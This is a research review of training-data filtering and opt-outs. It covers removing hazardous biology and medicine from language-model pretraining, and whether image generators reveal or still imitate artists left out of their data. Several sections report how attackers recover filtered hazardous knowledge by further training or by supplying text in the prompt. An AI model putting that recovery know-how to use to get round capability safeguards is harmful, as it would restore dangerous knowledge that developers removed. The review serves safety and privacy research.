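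These results complicate a common test of whether a developer used someone's work. An author who gets a chatbot to continue a page of her novel has good evidence that it learned the page, but it could have learned the page from quotations on fan sites even if the developer left the book out of the training set.

A model cannot infer a censored fact that the remaining text does not contain or imply. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models trained on historical text up to a cutoff date on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models predicted descriptions of events after their cutoff less well overall than descriptions of earlier ones. Nobody can deduce the date of a battle from newspapers printed years before it. At the other extreme, a model that is good enough at mathematics could derive a theorem from its axioms even if every copy of the proof were deleted. Most of the information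 developers want to remove falls between these extremes.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

The strongest evidence that removal can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered hazardous biology out of a language model's training data. It measured what the model had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

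The full filter first searched each document for terms from a list, then sent any document with two or more to a small classifier trained to distinguish the hazardous subject from ordinary biology. Over 90 per cent of documents passed the word check and skipped the classifier, so filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strictest version had no classifier and removed every document that failed the word check, about 8 per cent of the main dataset. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each.

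A multiple-choice score can exaggerate what a model has learned. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately, without showing the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. Filtering also lowered the multiple-choice scores, though by less than the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

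Filtering was far more durable than the added safeguards. When the researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the others. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. This fits the earlier finding that unlearned models relearn removed facts faster than a model that never learned them. Adding documents with false information about the subject was no better than filtering alone and often raised the scores.

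The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered just over half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly. They warn that a stronger attack might recover more.

### How much the rest of the data supplies

Later studies have found effects of very different sizes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. The score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores in other subjects did not drop significantly.

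Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents. When they added the one with the best score to the filter as a second check on real training data, the score for hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from the real ones.

Deleting whole documents is also a crude way to remove a subject. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this as a reason to filter individual tokens and keep the rest of each document. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. Their filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.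 Scores fell slightly in biology but not in unrelated subjects. One filtered model suggested cancer and heart disease as possible causes when asked about dry lips.

Rathi and Radford also calculated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest model trained with token filtering, it would need about one 7,000th of the computation used to train that model. Removing entire documents was much less effective, and the fraction was about one 30th.

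Filtering out some subjects has little effect on what a model learns about them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on simple children's stories, without those on certain topics. On stories about deadlines, one of the missing topics, the model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65 per cent of its training. Most of the words and plots in such stories also occur in others, so the model had learned them anyway. Medicine, by contrast, has its own vocabulary and many facts that rarely appear elsewhere. The two studies used models of different sizes, so the figures of 65 per cent and one 7,000th are not strictly comparable, but the choice of subject probably explains part of such a large difference.

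The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be abusive, or willing to help with a harmful request, without any specialist knowledge. They note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

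Labelling errors leave some of the subject being filtered out in the training data, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can instead train on all the data but direct what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate group of parameters, then remove them later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports earlier research in which this method succeeded when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for filtering to work. Roland and colleagues also found that this method removed a subject far better than filtering did when labels were incomplete.

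### Larger models

Filtering has so far appeared to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the difference between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same from 50 million to 5 billion. This trend seems to contradict the city experiment, in which the more capable model was better at inferring what the text left out.

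The two findings are compatible, because the filtering studies compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with and without the proteins of viruses. They measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore improved about a third as much, though they had never trained on a viral protein. On other proteins, filtering made almost no difference.

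Even if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as they grow, a large enough filtered model may still reach a level of ability that a developer considers dangerous. None of these studies trained a filtered model with more than 7 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether or when this would happen.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend will reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past a filter or from a few that a user provides. A reader of a forum post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* made a stronger objection. The reader argued that a model cannot be very intelligent if a filter can so easily keep it from dangerous knowledge, because an intelligent model that had learned a lot of chemistry and biology ought to generalise from it. This objection is strongest for conclusions that follow from general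 principles. It is weaker for results that had to be discovered by experiment, because many different results may be consistent with the same principles.

O'Brien also expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but doubts that it will hold up as models improve. O'Brien has pointed out that negative results from OpenAI are hard to reconcile with successes at Anthropic and in *Deep Ignorance*, and has called for more open research on filtering.

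### Text that the user supplies

Filtering the training set does not stop a model from using information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. They designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the summary and hard without it. The models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the summary.

A safeguard called circuit breaking prevented this. It alters a trained model to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject, even when the answer is in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but no model in the study withstood an attacker who could both supply the text and train the model further.

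The extra danger from supplied text depends on who could find it. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can retrieve the information for the model, a person could use the same tool directly. The model may still make the material easier to understand. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit from this weakness by letting only vetted users connect the model to a specialist database. Roland and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with removable parameters, in which one training run produces a single model and the provider switches on the parts that each user is allowed to use.

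A provider can also teach a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that models without medical training could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models. After refusal training, the models filtered by token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. Because these refusals cover the whole subject, they do not single out any particular fact.

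Nobody can control what users add to a model with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance with modest computation, though their largest model needed more than the smaller ones. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Getting the data is much easier when the removed material is public and easy to identify.

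*DETER* (2026) tries to use the removed data instead of discarding it. At intervals during training, its method uses that data to suppress the subject across all of the model's parameters, so that teaching the model the subject later would take more training. An attacker therefore has no separate group of parameters to restore.

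## Artists left out of image-generator training data

Some artists ask developers not to train image generators on their work, and organisations such as Spawning collect these opt-outs and pass them on. When a developer honours an opt-out, the training set has a gap. Can an outsider who studies the generator detect that the artist is missing? And can the generator imitate the artist's style anyway?

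Generators trained on very large collections can often imitate a painter whose pictures were left out, because they learn the style from other pictures. They may also fail to imitate a painter whose pictures were all included. An attacker therefore probably cannot tell from a generator's imitations which artists opted out, unless the attacker has some other clue.

### Searching a map of art for holes

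In the 2022 essay *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*, Gwern described a way to find gaps among artworks. A program turns every artwork in the training set into an embedding and uses the parts that represent style, so that works in similar styles lie close together. The next step is to look for "suspicious holes", regions that the generator rates as likely but where few real works lie.

Gwern wanted to use the holes to invent styles. A hole beside Impressionism might be a direction that Impressionist painters could have taken but did not. If a user asked for an Impressionist picture, the generator could offer a dozen, each in a style from a different nearby hole.

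The same search looks like an attack if a hole might be where a living artist's work was removed. It would then resemble the search for empty patches in synthetic data, where a filter had deleted everything close to a real record. But the attacker would need a good deal of access. They would need the generator's parameters, or an interface that reveals its probabilities, to rate regions as likely or unlikely, and the training set or something close to it to count the real works. An attacker who has the training set and suspects a particular artist was left out can search it for the artist's name and pictures. The map would help only in finding artists the attacker had not thought of.

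### Why a hole seldom points to a missing artist

Most holes in the map correspond to art that nobody made. Gwern's 2026 follow-up essay, *Style-Aware Generative Models*, describes each real work as surrounded by plausible works that someone could have created at the time but did not. On the map, these look the same as works that an artist withdrew. If, for example, a search found 10,000 holes and 50 of them were due to opt-outs, a hole picked at random would have a 0.5 per cent chance of marking an artist who opted out. Other holes belong to artists whose work nobody photographed or put online.

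The search also works badly for artists with the most distinctive styles, whose absence ought to be easiest to notice. A generator can rate a region as likely only if something in its training set supports that rating. If an artist painted like nobody else and all of their work is missing from the training set, the generator will probably rate the region as unlikely, and the search will miss it. The region for an artist who painted much like others will be rated as likely, but the others' works already fill it, so the search finds no gap. The attack on synthetic data did not have this problem, because the attacker knew roughly where points ought to fall before the filter deleted any.

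Even for an artist between these extremes, chance variation can hide the gap. Suppose, in a hypothetical collection, that an artist withdraws 50 works and the attacker counts the works in the surrounding region. If works fall independently, the count in a region expected to hold n works typically varies by about the square root of n.

| Works expected in the region | Typical variation by chance | Size of the 50-work gap, in multiples of that variation |
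|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

The smallest region has only half the expected works, a shortfall that would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million regions of that size. Among regions of the largest region's size, nearly one in three would be short by 50 or more works by chance.

A gap would be harder to detect in a real collection than in this example. The attacker has to estimate the expected number of works from the generator, and a 1 per cent error in an estimate of 10,000 is 100 works, twice the size of the gap. Works are also not distributed independently. Painters belong to schools, one prolific artist may fill a region with hundreds of pictures, and websites copy some works far more often than others, so counts vary by much more than the square root of the expected number.

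The attacker also can't rule out chance by generating more datasets, as they could with synthetic data, because there is only one history of art. Sampling more pictures from the generator doesn't help either, because it was trained after the artist's work was removed, and no filter stops it from producing pictures in the empty region.

In a later essay, Gwern proposes a map that might make gaps easier to interpret. It would arrange works mainly by date, with each one near its predecessors and successors, so that a missing link between an earlier and a later work might stand out. Gwern thinks that people could infer missing works from such a map, and that it might suggest what a lost ancestor of known pictures looked like, though overconfidence would be likely. The essay reports no experiment. The method would work best for influential artists, because their successors would still be in the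 data, but an attacker could usually name those artists without a map.

### Switching off one artist at a time

The map compares the generator's ratings with real works, but an attacker might also look for traces of an omission in the pictures the generator makes. Whether they can find any depends on how much those pictures would have differed with the artist included. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured this difference for several collections of images.

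The models were diffusion models, which, like most image generators, make a picture by removing random noise step by step. The direct way to measure an artist's influence is to retrain the model without that artist's work and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. Doing this for all 744 artists would require training 744 more models.

Dai and Gifford avoided this by building a generator from several smaller diffusion models, each trained on a different selection of the artists. At every step, the generator averages the models' predictions. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off every model trained on that artist's work and generate the picture again with the rest. The removal is complete because the remaining models never trained on that work, whereas the approximate unlearning methods used on language models often leave traces.

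The models that train on each artist's work must be chosen so that removing one artist does not remove any other. For example, with four models, A to D, each of six artists can have their work assigned to a different pair (A and B, A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D, or C and D). Switching off A and B removes the first artist. Every other artist's work went to C, D or both, so it still has some influence. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. Twelve models allow 924 ways of choosing six, which is enough for 744 artists. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier paper on the same method, describes generators with 22 or 24 models, each trained on about half of the data.

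The pictures were about as good as those from ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data, but blurrier when the training set was small.

### How the influence shrinks

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford made the versions that would have resulted from leaving out each source in turn, and measured how far each version was from the original. They call the largest of these distances the counterfactual radius. If a picture's radius is small, no single source made much difference to it.

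The researchers trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. In 16 of them a source was a single image, in six it was all the photographs of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist. The average radius fell as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of images divided the radius by about the same factor. The size of the training set accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the radius when the researchers compared pictures pixel by pixel, and 59 per cent when they compared embeddings that represent what a picture shows. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

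Removing a painter's work had different effects in the two art collections. MetFaces, a set of faces from artworks, supplied 1,336 training images by 744 artists. The training picture closest to one generated image was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work, the generator produced a clearly different picture. ArtBench supplied 50,000 works by 2,108 artists. One image generated from that collection was closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged, so his work had little influence on it despite the resemblance.

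Dai and Gifford tested whether their unusual design had caused the result. They trained an ordinary diffusion model from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 images of handwritten digits, once on each full set and once with each image left out, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius again fell as the set grew.

The radius might also have fallen because one source makes up a smaller share of a larger collection. To test this, the researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and always removed one group, about 3 images out of 256 or about 85 out of 8,192. The radius still fell as the collection grew, even though the share removed stayed constant. It also fell in generators that follow text prompts, in generators that produce a requested class of image, and when the researchers processed each image the same number of times in small and large sets.

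In a few cases, no single source in the training data influenced the generated image. Dai and Gifford trained a generator on 190 groups of digit images whose pixels were either black or white. For 14 of the 3,731 digits it generated, removing any one group from the training data changed no pixels.

They suggest this happens because a large collection contains the same information many times over. If a hundred painters show how evening light falls on water, the generator can learn it without any one of them. If this conjecture is right, removing near-duplicates makes a collection less repetitive and so may make the influence of each remaining source easier to detect, even while it reduces the risk that the model memorises a picture.

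### What the measurements leave open

Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time, a limitation noted in the earlier paper, so their results do not show what happens when many artists leave together. In the counting example, if 50 painters of one school each withdrew 50 works from a region of 10,000, the shortfall would be 2,500, or 25 times the typical variation. That gap would be easy to see, but it would reveal only which school had withdrawn works, not which painters. Dai says in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) that a model trained on art could not exist if every artist withdrew.

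The collections were also far smaller than commercial ones, which contain up to about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as the largest set tested. The 2024 paper extrapolates the trend to 100 million images and predicts differences that would be very hard to see, but nobody has measured the radius at that scale. The trend for artists rests on only two collections, and they contain different kinds of images: one has only faces and the other has all sorts of paintings. The evidence for single images is firmer because the researchers varied the size of the set while keeping the kind of image the same.

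Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which generators trained on about a billion images still produced near-copies of training pictures, at a rate of around one in a million. Averages can hide such rare cases. A near-copy shows that a picture was in the training set, so it doesn't help anyone find one that was left out.

The study measured pictures generated from the same starting noise, and in the art collections the researchers did not ask for particular artists by name. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of removing all of Picasso's work and still getting an image that resembles a Picasso. The study did not test this. The study shows that a typical picture hardly depends on any one artist, but not that a generator trained without Picasso's work could still imitate him on request.

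### Testing a name

An attacker who suspects that an artist opted out can test whether adding the artist's name to a prompt changes the picture. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for 110 artists whose names are popular in prompts. They generated each picture twice from the same starting noise, with and without the artist's name, and measured how similar the two were. With short prompts, the average similarity was 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.57 for its successor SDXL and 0.63 for PixArt-Σ, where a lower number means that the name changed the picture more. With long prompts, it rose to between 0.64 and 0.82, because the other instructions diluted the effect of the name.

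Su and colleagues also tried two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. In these, an artist's name often had little or no effect, even in a short prompt. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, but that the generators may still be able to produce the artist's style if a user describes it.

The test can therefore reveal a gap, but it shows little about individual artists in these two generators because so many names fail. A failure would be more revealing if one famous name failed while similar ones worked, as happened with the blocked names in ChatGPT. Even then, the artist's pictures might be in the training set with captions that do not mention the artist. Automatic captions, which describe what a picture shows, could cause this even if nobody had opted out.

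Many artists also have too few pictures in the training data for a generator to imitate their style by name. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated how many pictures by an artist are needed. They took 400 classical and 400 modern artists and counted each one's pictures in the public datasets used to train four generators. They searched the captions for the artist's name, then used a classifier to discard images that did not show the artist's work. The classifier was needed because, across artists and celebrities, only about 60 per cent of the images whose captions contained a name showed the person or style.

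They then had each generator make 1,000 pictures per artist, scored how closely these resembled the artist's real works, and ordered the artists from fewest training pictures to most. The scores stayed low at first and then jumped. The number of training pictures at which they jumped is the imitation threshold. For art styles it was between 208 and 416, depending on the generator and on whether the artists were classical or modern.

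The most direct check was to train models on new subjects with different numbers of images, and the resulting thresholds were within about 10 per cent of the estimates. For an earlier version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), an art expert also rated generated pictures for 20 styles, and the ratings agreed with that version's threshold 95 per cent of the time. But the threshold describes art styles in general, and the researchers say their method cannot estimate it for one artist such as Van Gogh. They also assume the other artists in the collection do not affect how well a generator imitates a given one. They found support for this in their data, but the assumption is least certain for a painter with many followers.

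Because of the threshold, a failed imitation is weak evidence that an artist opted out. Of the 400 classical artists, 19 had no pictures in the count for the collection behind Stable Diffusion 1.1, including the Spanish painter Francesco Ribalta, who died in 1628. Many more had fewer than 200. An attacker who tried all 400 names would find hundreds of apparent gaps, almost none of them due to an opt-out request.

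### Producing the style anyway

The threshold also suggests that an opt-out can work, since a generator should not be able to imitate an artist by name if fewer than about 200 of the artist's pictures remain. But removing enough of them is difficult. The earlier version of the study found a few artists whom the generator imitated well despite a low count, and most of them also appeared under other names. The collection contained 19 pictures by Gustav Adolf Mossa under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". For Wilhelm von Kaulbach the figures were 81 and 978. A filter that searched captions for the full name would have missed nearly all of these pictures.

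Other people's pictures can also replace an artist's own in the training data. Gwern gives the example of the *Mona Lisa* in a later essay. If a developer deleted the painting but kept the parodies, a user could probably ask for the Simpsons parody in the style of Leonardo da Vinci and get something almost identical to the original. The painting is redundant as training data because so many other pictures refer to it. To find out what the painting contributed, Gwern suggests also deleting everything that descends from it, including the parodies and perhaps, to a lesser degree, much of later Western art.

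Dai makes a similar point about David Hockney in Yavuz's article. Even if a developer removed all of Hockney's work, parodies of *A Bigger Splash* and other works based on it might let a generator produce something like it. Dai calls such scenarios speculative, and nobody seems to have tested this one. The result would depend on how many such works exist. A famous painting has thousands, while a working illustrator with a few hundred followers may have none, so an opt-out probably protects the illustrator's style better than Hockney's.

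Leaving an artist out of the training data raises the same difficulty as censoring facts, which a language model can still learn from near-duplicates or infer from the remaining text. An attacker gains little from this, because if a generator produces a convincing Hockney splash, the attacker can't tell whether the training set contained the painting, photographs of it in a gallery or only imitations. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, observes in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that a reliable method of tracing pictures to their sources would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. Grimmelmann thinks such methods will fail for the generators that matter, and courts will have to find other ways to assess copying.

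### Learning a style from a few paintings

A user can also supply the missing style. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2025), in *Opt-In Art*, tested this with a generator trained almost entirely on photographs. From a large set of photographs, they removed those whose captions mentioned art, then those that a program rated as similar to art, which left about 9.1 million images. They looked through 10,000 of these and found 71 that contained some form of art, more than half of them sculptures, and no paintings. The full set could still contain a few thousand paintings, but that would be a tiny fraction of the number an ordinary generator trains on. Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on more than 191 million images containing art.

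The researchers also had to keep art out of the rest of the system. Many generators interpret prompts with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, which may already represent artistic styles. The researchers replaced it with BERT, which was trained only on text and so may have processed descriptions of paintings but no actual paintings.

Ren and colleagues then chose 17 artists and between 9 and 50 paintings by each, 22 on average. For each artist, they fine-tuned the generator by training a small add-on, called an adapter, which left the original parameters unchanged. The training rewarded pictures in the artist's style when the prompt asked for it and kept the generator's pictures for other prompts as they were.

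The researchers showed people three real works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. People preferred the adapted photograph model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2 per cent of the time, although the adapted model's pictures were less faithful to the content of the prompt. They preferred it only 31.5 per cent of the time to Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a method that transfers a style to new pictures. StyleAligned did much worse when applied to the photograph model, so training on a large amount of art still helps.

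The 22 paintings used in fine-tuning are far fewer than Verma and colleagues' threshold of 200 or more, but the two figures measure different things. In their study, the generator had to link a name to an artist's pictures scattered among hundreds of millions or billions of others, whereas in fine-tuning the 22 paintings are the only new material. Removing an artist from the training set makes a user take more steps to imitate the artist, but cannot prevent the imitation if the paintings are online and the generator allows fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and note that restricting training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style.

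They also used a method for tracing generated pictures back to training images. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the five most influential training images were all Picasso paintings. For one in the style of Matisse and one in the style of Lichtenstein, the most influential images were photographs. Dai and Gifford's results are a reason to treat such tracing with caution, but these findings fit the idea that ordinary pictures of the world already contain much of what a model needs to imitate a style.

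A user who trains an adapter on an artist's paintings already has those paintings, and learns nothing from the generator about whether the artist was in its training set. The threat to the artist is imitation, which an opt-out would not prevent even if it left no trace.

### When the gap could show again

No published attack seems to have identified an omitted artist, or recovered an omitted work, from the gap alone. This is weak evidence that such attacks are difficult, since few people may have tried. The stronger reasons, given above, are that most gaps are art nobody has made, that similar works cover the rest, and that one artist hardly changes a large model, though each of these reasons can fail.

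The last two fail in small or specialised collections. Removing Campin clearly changed a picture when the training set had 1,336 works. Suppose a game studio trains a generator on the drawings of its 12 illustrators, and one of them withdraws. If none of the others draws the same subjects, the generator may become poor at, say, horses. A colleague who knows who used to draw the horses could easily guess who withdrew. This attacker doesn't need a map, because knowing who should be in the collection narrows the search to 12 names.

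Access to two versions of a generator would help an attacker even when the training collection is large, as it does with tables and text. The attacker could compare how well each version fits a candidate's pictures and look for the artist on whom the newer version has got worse. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same comparison to find which group of training images, such as an artistic style, contributed most to a generated picture. It calculates how much better the full model fits the picture than a version that has unlearned one group, and attributes the picture mainly to the group whose removal worsens the fit most.

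This method identified the main group more reliably than looking for similar images did. Retraining without each group would be more exact, but on CIFAR-10 unlearning was about 100 times faster. Murata and colleagues removed whole styles or object classes, a much larger change than removing one artist among thousands, and they knew which group was missing from each model. An attacker would have to infer the missing group from the two models, which their paper does not test.

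Developers can make this comparison harder by changing other things at the same time, as they usually do in a new generator. If the new version is worse at imitating thousands of artists, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 seems to be when prompted with their names, the comparison doesn't single anyone out. The risk is greater when a developer retrains or unlearns only to honour a few removal requests and leaves the old version available for download.

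If an organisation publishes its list of opt-outs, reading it would be the easiest way for an attacker to find out which artists were left out, with no need to study the generator. Replacing the names with digital fingerprints of the pictures would not help much, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of an online picture and check whether it is on the list. Many artists will not mind, since they have objected in public. Those who would rather keep their objections private, perhaps because they work for a company that makes image generators, need a list that only developers can read. But artists then have to trust that the organisation has listed their request, and journalists and researchers cannot check whether developers have complied.
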